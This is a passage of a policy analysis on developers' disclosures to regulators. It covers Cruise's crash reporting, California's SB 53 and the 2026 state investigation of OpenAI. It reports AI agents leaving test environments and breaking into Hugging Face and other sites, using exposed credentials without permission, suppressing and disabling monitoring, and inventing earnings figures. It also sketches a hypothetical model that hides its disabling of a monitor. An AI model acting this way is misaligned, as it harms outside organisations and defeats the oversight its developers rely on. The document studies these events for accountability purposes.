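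Cruise has a reasonable case on several points. A human driver caused the accident, and the first news reports got it wrong. Cruise began contacting officials, unprompted, about three hours after the crash. Its senior director of federal affairs, Eric Danko, defended the company's dealings with NHTSA and said that the agency could have asked questions. That argument is weak because NHTSA had already asked, in an email before the meeting, how the car moved after the impact.

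The engineer Luu wrote in a commentary on the report that the conduct it condemned was normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most major tech companies. If Luu is right, that does not excuse Cruise, but it should worry authorities that receive reports from AI developers, because the developers' staff often come from the same industry.

Cruise accepted all of the firm's conclusions and published the report, except for some confidential engineering details in an appendix. Vogt and several other senior people had left by then.

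### What each authority punished

The DMV acted first, on 24 October 2023, by suspending Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise then stopped driverless operations in its other cities, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds to such collisions.

| Authority | Consequence | What it treated as the wrong |
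|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits, October 2023 | Silence about the second movement at the 3 October meeting, and unsafe behaviour by the car |
| CPUC | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 | Withholding a full account for 15 days |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra oversight, September 2024 | Incomplete written reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement, November 2024 | A false record meant to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation |

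In its suspension order, the California DMV relied partly on a rule against misrepresenting safety information. It applied the rule to something Cruise had left out, and said the omission had kept it from evaluating the cars properly and in time.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) did not need to show bad intent either. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explained that a company can break the agency's rules by leaving out facts essential to understanding an event, and accused Cruise of misleading the public with a blog post that claimed it had "proactively shared information". Cruise offered $75,000 to settle, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*. It paid the maximum of $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) broke down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days. SFist's *Cruise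 Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reported that the regulators had rejected calls for their own inquiry and that Cruise had paid the injured woman $8 million.

The CPUC stopped counting days of violation on 19 October, when the full video arrived. The written answer that came with it still did not mention the dragging, so the agency in effect accepted the raw evidence as a full account. NHTSA, by contrast, penalised Cruise for filing an incomplete first report, while acknowledging that the company had already sent the video. Its order also requires regular reports on Cruise's operations, software updates and traffic violations. According to the order, Cruise had to add details to its reports on four other crashes.

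Prosecutors used a deferred prosecution agreement, the kind of deal Boeing had made in 2021. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, leaving out the dragging made the first report inaccurate as well as incomplete, given what NHTSA required. This was a stronger case than the one over the half-truth about Patrick Thompson's loans, because the form had asked specifically about events after the crash. Cruise admitted the charge, which included an intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. That admission is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier, although an intent to influence an investigation is easier to prove than an intent to deceive. No court tested either account.

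The three payments to the authorities come to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of what Cruise reportedly paid the woman. Losing the permits surely hurt more, since it suspended the company's driverless business in California. The DMV imposed that penalty three weeks after the accident, without having to prove what anyone at Cruise intended.

### Is complete raw evidence enough?

The briefing for the city departments shows that a video can be adequate without an explanation. Officials there had a working video, could replay it, and noticed the dragging without help. NHTSA's staff also noticed it once they had their own copy. At a meeting on 13 October, an NHTSA official told Cruise that the car's second movement worried the agency, and gave the car's speed as about 7.5 miles per hour.

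But other officials who were shown the same video that day missed the second movement, for reasons that had little to do with their expertise. The connection was bad, or they looked away, or they were focused on the Nissan because Cruise had told them to be. The DMV said it learned of the second movement only by talking to another agency, which the law firm JNY Law identifies as NHTSA. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road until the suspension, apparently without a fix for the fault.

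Sending more footage did not help. On 10 October the DMV asked for nine camera views of the accident, from a minute before the impact until the police had the car's self-driving system switched off. Cruise prepared a nine-minute video with six views, but it was less informative than the original 45-second version because it left out the low front cameras, which showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. The DMV asked for the 45-second version again, and Cruise uploaded it the same day.

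A 45-second video of a car running someone over is also about as easy to understand as raw evidence gets. Suppose the developer of the model that scored 18 out of 100 gives the authority complete transcripts of both its test runs, including the one with tools, without comment. At ten minutes each, an official would need more than 33 hours to read all 200 transcripts, and she would still have to work out which attempts had succeeded and add up the score. The developer could tell her in one sentence that the model scored 31% with tools. If it knows the score and leaves her to work it out, it can truthfully say that it withheld nothing, but she will probably decide without the figure.

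A developer can't always know which part of its evidence matters most, but Cruise did. Its staff had written down the questions they expected from NHTSA and drafted answers about the second movement. An authority could require every report to include the hardest questions the developer expects and its answers to them.

The list could not replace the raw evidence, though. NHTSA said it learned from watching the video that the crash reports were incomplete. If its staff had seen only the written reports, they would have had an account that ended at the collision, and they might have learned about the dragging from *Forbes*, which published a local politician's description of it on 6 October.

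## California's frontier AI law: safety reports sent to an emergency-services office

Since January 2026, a California law usually called SB 53 has required AI developers to send reports about dangerous AI models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The official who receives a report may have only a few sentences from the developer, whereas NHTSA could check Cruise's crash reports against a video.

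In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside safety audits (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The law that followed was a compromise, and analysts for the California Assembly described it as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

### What developers must publish and report

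The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A model that reached the same abilities with less computing would fall outside the law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

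The reports concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

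| Document | Who receives it | When | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | The public | Yearly review, and 30 days to publish a material change | How the developer approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and outside testing |
| Transparency report | The public | No later than a new model's release | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results |
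| Internal-use summary (large developers) | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | A summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models |
| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | The date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of it, and whether it involved internal use |

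The framework matters most because a large developer must follow it. In the invented case of the model that solved 18 out of 100 tasks, the 20% limit would become legally binding once the developer put it in its framework. But SB 53 only requires the developer to describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds, so it could have chosen 40%, or applied the limit only to tests without tools. The law also doesn't define an adequate assessment. It sets no minimum number of tasks, has no rule about tools or time limits, and doesn't require developers to list every run. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them.

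The law prescribes even less content for the internal-use summary. A developer that made no assessment in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise. Its framework must cover how it assesses the risks of internal use, so a developer that promised quarterly assessments would break the law by skipping one. But it could have promised fewer assessments.

Few events count as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic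 broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. The developers could therefore argue that they had no duty to report the attacks, provided nobody was hurt and the agents had not deceived them in this way.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be the police, so the Office of Emergency Services might not learn of the incident until two weeks later.

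### A short and plain statement

American lawyers know the phrase "short and plain statement" from the rules for starting a lawsuit, where it means the gist of the plaintiff's claim. Requiring one should spare officials anything like the 900-item lists that patent applicants sent their examiners. In a lawsuit, though, each side can later demand the other's documents and question its witnesses.

Suppose a developer reports, "While doing internal coding work, our model disabled a monitoring tool and hid this from staff. We restored the tool and found no harm." An official can understand this, but an expert would want to know how long the model ran unmonitored, which systems it could reach, and whether earlier versions had done the same. She would also ask how the developer checked for harm during the period when the tool wasn't recording the model's actions.

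SB 53 doesn't expressly allow the office to demand answers to these questions. An official can call the developer, but the developer can decline to elaborate without violating SB 53, though other state laws may still give investigators powers of their own. Developers also don't clearly have to update their reports. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended version, whereas NHTSA required Cruise to report anything material it learned later. The prosecution of Boeing's chief technical pilot depended on a similar failure to correct earlier statements.

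The office must review incident reports from developers and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 it must also publish yearly totals with the developers' names removed. The office must keep the internal-use summaries secure and limit access to staff who need to know, but the law does not expressly require anyone to review them. Nor does it include them in the list of reports the office may pass on. An official who can't understand a summary may therefore be unsure whether she is allowed to show it to a specialist at another agency.

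The office has 1,914 positions and a $3 billion budget, most of it for grants and special programmes, according to a March paper by the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). None of the nine divisions the paper lists is devoted to AI. Developers file their reports through a portal on the page of the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center's staff should be well placed to understand a theft of model weights, but understanding a test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen requires different training.

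The office employs at least one person who has studied the law closely, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. The report describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to verify what they claim. SB 53 is much weaker on verification, since the office cannot use it to order a test, inspect a developer's records or require access to a model. Ziosi and colleagues say California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

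The office may stop receiving some incident reports. It can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's, and developers may then follow that rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to report anything to California.

### Misleading statements, redactions and fines

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans are broader than the law in Patrick Thompson's case, which covered only false statements.

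The developer of the 18-in-100 model could still try to defend leaving out the 31% run under an exemption for statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". An engineer who honestly forgot the second run might satisfy the first condition, but a company that kept no list of its runs would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable. The nuclear regulators in the North Anna case were stricter, since they punished false statements that the company sincerely believed. California's exemption is also difficult for a lay authority to apply, because it has to understand why a developer might discount a test in which the model searched the web before it can decide whether leaving out that run was reasonable.

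SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the original for five years, which preserves evidence for a later lawsuit. The law doesn't require them to send the original to the office, so an official reading the published report sees the same redactions as everyone else.

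Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one could break the ban on misleading statements without facing this fine. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. California's utilities commission fined Cruise for each day it withheld a full account, but a court might treat one misleading AI report as one violation however long it stayed online.

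The law gives some protection to people who know what a report has left out. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An engineer on another team who saw the 31% result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

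### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its own framework required for such a model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

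The dispute concerned a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column lists what OpenAI must do when a model reaches High cybersecurity capability. For "large-scale internal deployment", the requirements include strong safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The column sets no further condition on this requirement. The next column explains the risks, including that a model might bypass OpenAI's controls, and adds the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". This is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

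In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, published with the model's release, OpenAI argued that the condition in the column on risks also applied to the safeguards. The company conceded in a note that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every model with High cybersecurity capability needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify the wording in a later version of the framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

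The Midas Project's reading of the requirement is more natural, since a company that wanted to put a condition on a safeguard would normally state it next to the safeguard. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the framework elsewhere lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model with High capabilities. It would be odd to list the report there if every model with High capabilities needed one anyway.

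Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It said it had no evidence that the model did, based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. It also admitted that it had no robust test for this ability.

Other results in the card are mixed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre observed that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the harder, multi-stage attack challenges that the security company Irregular ran.

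OpenAI treated the two abilities differently. It could not rule out that the model had High cybersecurity capability, so it classed the model as High as a precaution. It also could not rule out long-range autonomy with a robust test, yet it proceeded as if the model lacked it. OpenAI could answer that the model had crossed every warning threshold for cybersecurity and that there was no comparable threshold for autonomy. But the requirement would then still depend on an ability that the company could not properly measure.

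The card also suggests that the disagreement had practical consequences. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring did not prevent harm well enough for a safeguards report on internal use. If the framework did require misalignment safeguards, at least this part of them would probably have fallen short.

A court would have to judge OpenAI's conduct separately from its statements. The good-faith exemption protects reasonable statements, such as a claim to have followed the framework, but it does not cover a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation. OpenAI's belief that its wording had a narrower meaning might therefore protect its public statements without excusing its conduct. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026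 over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents.

### The value of outside readers

OpenAI disclosed a good deal in this case, admitting the ambiguity, the lack of a robust autonomy test and the weakness of its monitoring. The Midas Project could compare these admissions with the framework because both documents were public, so California officials did not need to spot the problem themselves.

The confidential internal-use summaries have no such readers. Suppose OpenAI had told the Office of Emergency Services only that it monitored all internal use of the model through its standard software and had seen little sign of misalignment. Both statements would match the card. A lay official would probably find them reassuring, and SB 53 would not clearly require the company to add that the monitoring could not stop the model in time. The official might also not notice that the word "standard" leaves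 open whether employees could run the model through other, unmonitored software.

The office could publish a list of questions that it expects every internal-use summary to answer. Publishing the summaries in full would be riskier, because details of a company's internal security could help thieves and hackers. The office could ask what the model can do without approval, which systems it can reach, whether the monitoring can stop an action or only record it, and how much use escapes monitoring. It could also ask which safeguards the developer had decided its framework did not require, and why. SB 53 doesn't clearly require developers to answer, but if one ignored a published question, the omission would at least be visible.

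### New York's version and California's plans

New York's RAISE Act instead creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027. A dedicated office in an agency that supervises banks and insurers could learn to interpret these reports faster than an emergency service, though it will have to compete for the same few AI specialists.

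California has begun seeking expertise outside government. In September 2026, Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and another that creates a register of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires developers to use these assessors or auditors, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Later that month, he ordered state agencies to advise by 16 November on making such checks compulsory for frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and on requiring developers to report loss-of-control incidents.

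Under the resulting recommendations, the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed reviewers would have enough access to the models to test them and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The official with the 18-in-100 report would then also have a report from a reviewer who could find the missing run.

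That depends on how independent the reviewers are. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. Under the recommendations, officials might assign reviewers to developers and revoke the licences of reviewers who lack independence or skill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

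The state would also be able to shut down a model in an emergency. To use that power well, officials would have to understand a report of imminent danger within hours, which is much harder than reviewing one over several weeks. Reviewers who already knew the model could help, if the state could reach them quickly.

None of this is law yet. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that he wanted legislators to pass the changes within 30 days, before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

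The recommendations would cut the deadline for critical incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours. Officials would hear of a danger sooner, but the first report would often lack detail because the developer might not yet know what caused the incident. A shorter deadline would work better if developers also had to send a fuller account after investigating and answer the office's questions about it.

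## OpenAI's answers to California's questions about its test incidents

SB 53 doesn't let California's emergency office compel a developer to answer questions, but the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can issue subpoenas. He used this power after AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In November he sued OpenAI and accused it of thwarting his investigation, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI has published a great deal about the July incident, but Bonta also wants information about all the other incidents.

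### What OpenAI published in July and August

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, on 16 July. It knew an AI agent system was responsible but not whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

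The state and the company describe the discovery differently. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. According to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. Perhaps staff noticed something odd on their own network but understood how far it reached only with help from Hugging Face's statement. But OpenAI also wrote that it notified Hugging Face, so the accounts still disagree about who told whom. Dated messages between the two companies, which can be subpoenaed, would probably settle the question.

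Parts of the July announcement were hard for a lay reader to follow. OpenAI wrote that it had run the test "without production classifiers used to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity". Classifiers here are programs that detect and block dangerous behaviour. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues quoted this phrase in a letter to OpenAI, along with a commentator's paraphrase, "a lot of words for 'no guardrails,' essentially". The paraphrase is a little unfair, because OpenAI had also tried to isolate the test from the internet, but it is much clearer than the original.

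On 28 July OpenAI added that its review so far had found no other activity as severe or as large. It mentioned "a small number of cases" in which its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. The models had entered four of these accounts in the Hugging Face incident and "a few" in other tests. A reader could reasonably have concluded that little else had happened.

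OpenAI was franker in the technical report it published on 26 August. In late May, an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet, and an alert in June had not stopped the tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. It said the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what the team had seen in May or why it mattered.

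In the North Anna case, nuclear regulators treated the power company as knowing what its engineer knew. By that standard, OpenAI knew in May that its models were getting out, although its leaders apparently understood this only in July. An official who asks "when did you find out?" could honestly be told either date, so she should ask when any employee first saw the problem and when that person's managers heard about it.

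Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a report on the same day. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days and concentrated mostly on 7 to 13 July, according to the opening reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Outsiders have examined this part of OpenAI's account most closely, and it covers mainly one week of one incident.

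### Incidents that outsiders reported first

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring. OpenAI officials knew about the takeover but chose not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It had also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties made it public.

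OpenAI's explanation about the wiki is plausible if the purpose of disclosure is to describe each kind of misbehaviour once. An authority also needs to know how often each kind happens, and it can't learn that if the developer leaves out repetitions.

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models acting against their instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's investigators assess whether to make it public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no deadline for complex cases, including those in which it might have to notify someone outside the company. Those are probably the cases an authority would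 most want to hear about quickly.

The new deadlines would still be a large improvement. OpenAI discovered at least three of the six cases on 25 May, 114 days before publishing them, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one of them, a model looking up earnings figures for a California county used an exposed access key without permission, and invented the figures when it couldn't get them.

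OpenAI cautioned that the six reports described individual cases and were not evidence of how often models misbehave. That was a fair warning, but it means a reader of all six reports could not tell whether there were ten such cases or a thousand.

In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI found these interactions through its own review. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

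OpenAI was therefore often the first to describe what happened inside its own systems, where outsiders could see little. At Hugging Face and RubyGems, outsiders had their own evidence and spoke first. The German wiki incident is the most troubling because OpenAI knew about it, it involved an outside website, and the public heard about it from journalists.

### What Bonta asked for and what he received

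Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. He already had some influence over OpenAI because he had cleared its corporate restructuring a year earlier under a binding agreement. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described it as "additional questions regarding cybersecurity incidents and risks" and as part of an inquiry that went beyond Hugging Face. The announcement also invited anyone with information about similar incidents to contact his office.

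The lawsuit gives a better idea of what the state wanted. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta objects that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". A lawyer with no training in machine learning can ask for every known incident without knowing in advance which ones are interesting, just as the official with the 18-in-100 report could ask for every run of the test.

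Alabama's August subpoena took a narrower approach, defining the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly by reference to the events described in OpenAI's own blog post and any related events (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI could hardly dispute that the events in its post took place. But the post doesn't mention the German wiki, so a question limited to those events could leave it out.

According to Bonta, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. He complains that these messages gave only high-level descriptions of selected incidents.

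Every sentence in such a package could be accurate, but Bonta's staff could have found the public information and the blog posts without a subpoena. The messages might have been more useful, since OpenAI presumably wrote some of them to organisations whose systems its agents had entered. But a message warning a website's owner about a problem isn't written to help an investigator work out what went wrong.

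If Bonta's description is right, OpenAI gave his office explanations without the raw evidence, the reverse of what Cruise had given regulators. His staff could easily read the explanations, but they couldn't check them against logs or internal reports, or see which incidents OpenAI had left out.

### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to reconcile with the impression the company's July update gave. However, the update was about compromised accounts and platforms, while the later figure may cover much else, and OpenAI had also had more than three months to look for incidents.

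The number is hard to interpret without the details. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta was less careful when he announced the lawsuit, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office described it as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. An agent uploading a file in order to cite it might count as a loss of control, but few people would call that a cyber incident.

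OpenAI could correct this impression by giving the state a table that shows, for each incident, the date, what the agent did, whose systems it reached, how OpenAI found out and whom it told. If most of the 80 incidents were trivial, the table would help the company. Without it, a sceptical reader will suspect that they weren't trivial, much as the officials in the unravelling argument assume the worst of a silent developer.

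OpenAI may have good reasons for holding some details back. Descriptions of unrepaired security flaws could help hackers, and the organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered may not want publicity. These reasons apply less to an attorney general, who can agree to confidentiality, than to the public. OpenAI also had little time. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, and a company could easily need longer than that to collect and review the records of 80 incidents, though not to list them.

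### The lawsuit of 16 November

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. One claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community or a large number of people.

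Neither claim is based on SB 53, and the opening paragraphs of the complaint don't mention it. The state might still try to use a breach of SB 53 as an example of an "unlawful" practice. Bonta probably relied on older laws because SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly, and OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report any of the 80. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state focus on what OpenAI told the public about its testing, whether or not the company had to report the incidents.

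Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, such as by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who saw them. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company far more.

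Bonta uses the alleged obstruction to support his argument that nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the problem is, not as a separate claim. The usual remedy for a poor answer to a subpoena is a court order to comply, which would require a judge to compare specific questions with the answers given. The lawsuit may reach the same result more slowly. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) that it could produce "a fuller accounting" through discovery, when each side must give the other evidence. The state could also hire experts to read that evidence. A settlement could end the case before much of the evidence became public.

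No court has ruled on any of this. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a party believes but hasn't yet proved.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had briefed the attorney general's office multiple times and had not stonewalled. He pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

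The published reports are OpenAI's best evidence of good faith. In them, OpenAI disclosed that its staff saw warning signs in May, which a company trying to hide its mistakes would not have done. Bonta calls OpenAI's blog posts "self-serving", but he relies on the company's disclosures for some of his most damaging allegations, including that agents disabled monitoring.

The briefings are harder to assess. If officials heard detailed answers in meetings, the small number of documents would seem less concerning. But people often disagree later about what was said, as Cruise and the California DMV did about whether officials had seen footage of the car moving again. OpenAI could protect itself by sending a written summary after each briefing, and the state could reply with the questions it still considered open.

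Pusateri is also right that other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported theirs months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. That is a reasonable objection to suing only one company over unsafe testing, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI answered the questions in its subpoena.

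The company also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state disputes this, pointing to June, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Severity is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI may be thinking of how deeply its agents got into Hugging Face's systems, while a government would worry more about one of its own health databases. If a developer reports only the incidents it considers severe, it makes that judgement for the authority.

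### Does punishing reported incidents discourage reporting?

Developers could learn from this lawsuit that candour is dangerous, because OpenAI published its failures and the attorney general quoted them in court. He would have had much less material against a competitor that had published nothing. Private plaintiffs can use disclosures in the same way. Four days before Bonta sued, several campaign groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with a list of reported incidents.

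The opposite worry is that developers who face no penalty will report whatever suits them. So far, the events of 2026 give this worry more support. Before California opened its investigation, OpenAI decided to keep quiet about the German wiki, and other developers were also slow to report when no authority was suing them. OpenAI gave its count of more than 80 losses of control to an attorney general who was already investigating the company. It is too early to tell whether the lawsuit will make developers report less.

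A simple calculation connects the two worries. Suppose a developer cares only about money, and reporting an incident would cost it $1 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. If it hides the incident, it pays nothing unless outsiders find out. It will report only if the cost of getting caught, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than $1 million.

| Chance that outsiders find out | Cost of getting caught that makes reporting worthwhile, if reporting costs $1 million | The same, if reporting costs $200,000 |
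|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | More than $2 million | More than $400,000 |
| 1 in 4 | More than $4 million | More than $800,000 |
| 1 in 10 | More than $10 million | More than $2 million |
| 1 in 50 | More than $50 million | More than $10 million |

The maximum fine for one violation under SB 53 is $1 million. If that were the only cost of getting caught, it would never be enough to deter a developer from hiding an incident that also cost $1 million to report. If reporting cost $200,000, the fine would be enough when outsiders had at least a one-in-four chance of finding out. Developers also care about their reputations, and their staff may want to do the right thing, but the comparison suggests that leniency for those who report and penalties for those who hide work best together.

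Some incidents are much more likely to be caught than others. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. A dormant wiki has few visitors to notice anything wrong. When agents disable monitoring inside a developer's own systems, outsiders may never learn of it unless an employee talks. Leniency is most valuable for incidents that are hard to detect, because threats of punishment are least likely to work there.

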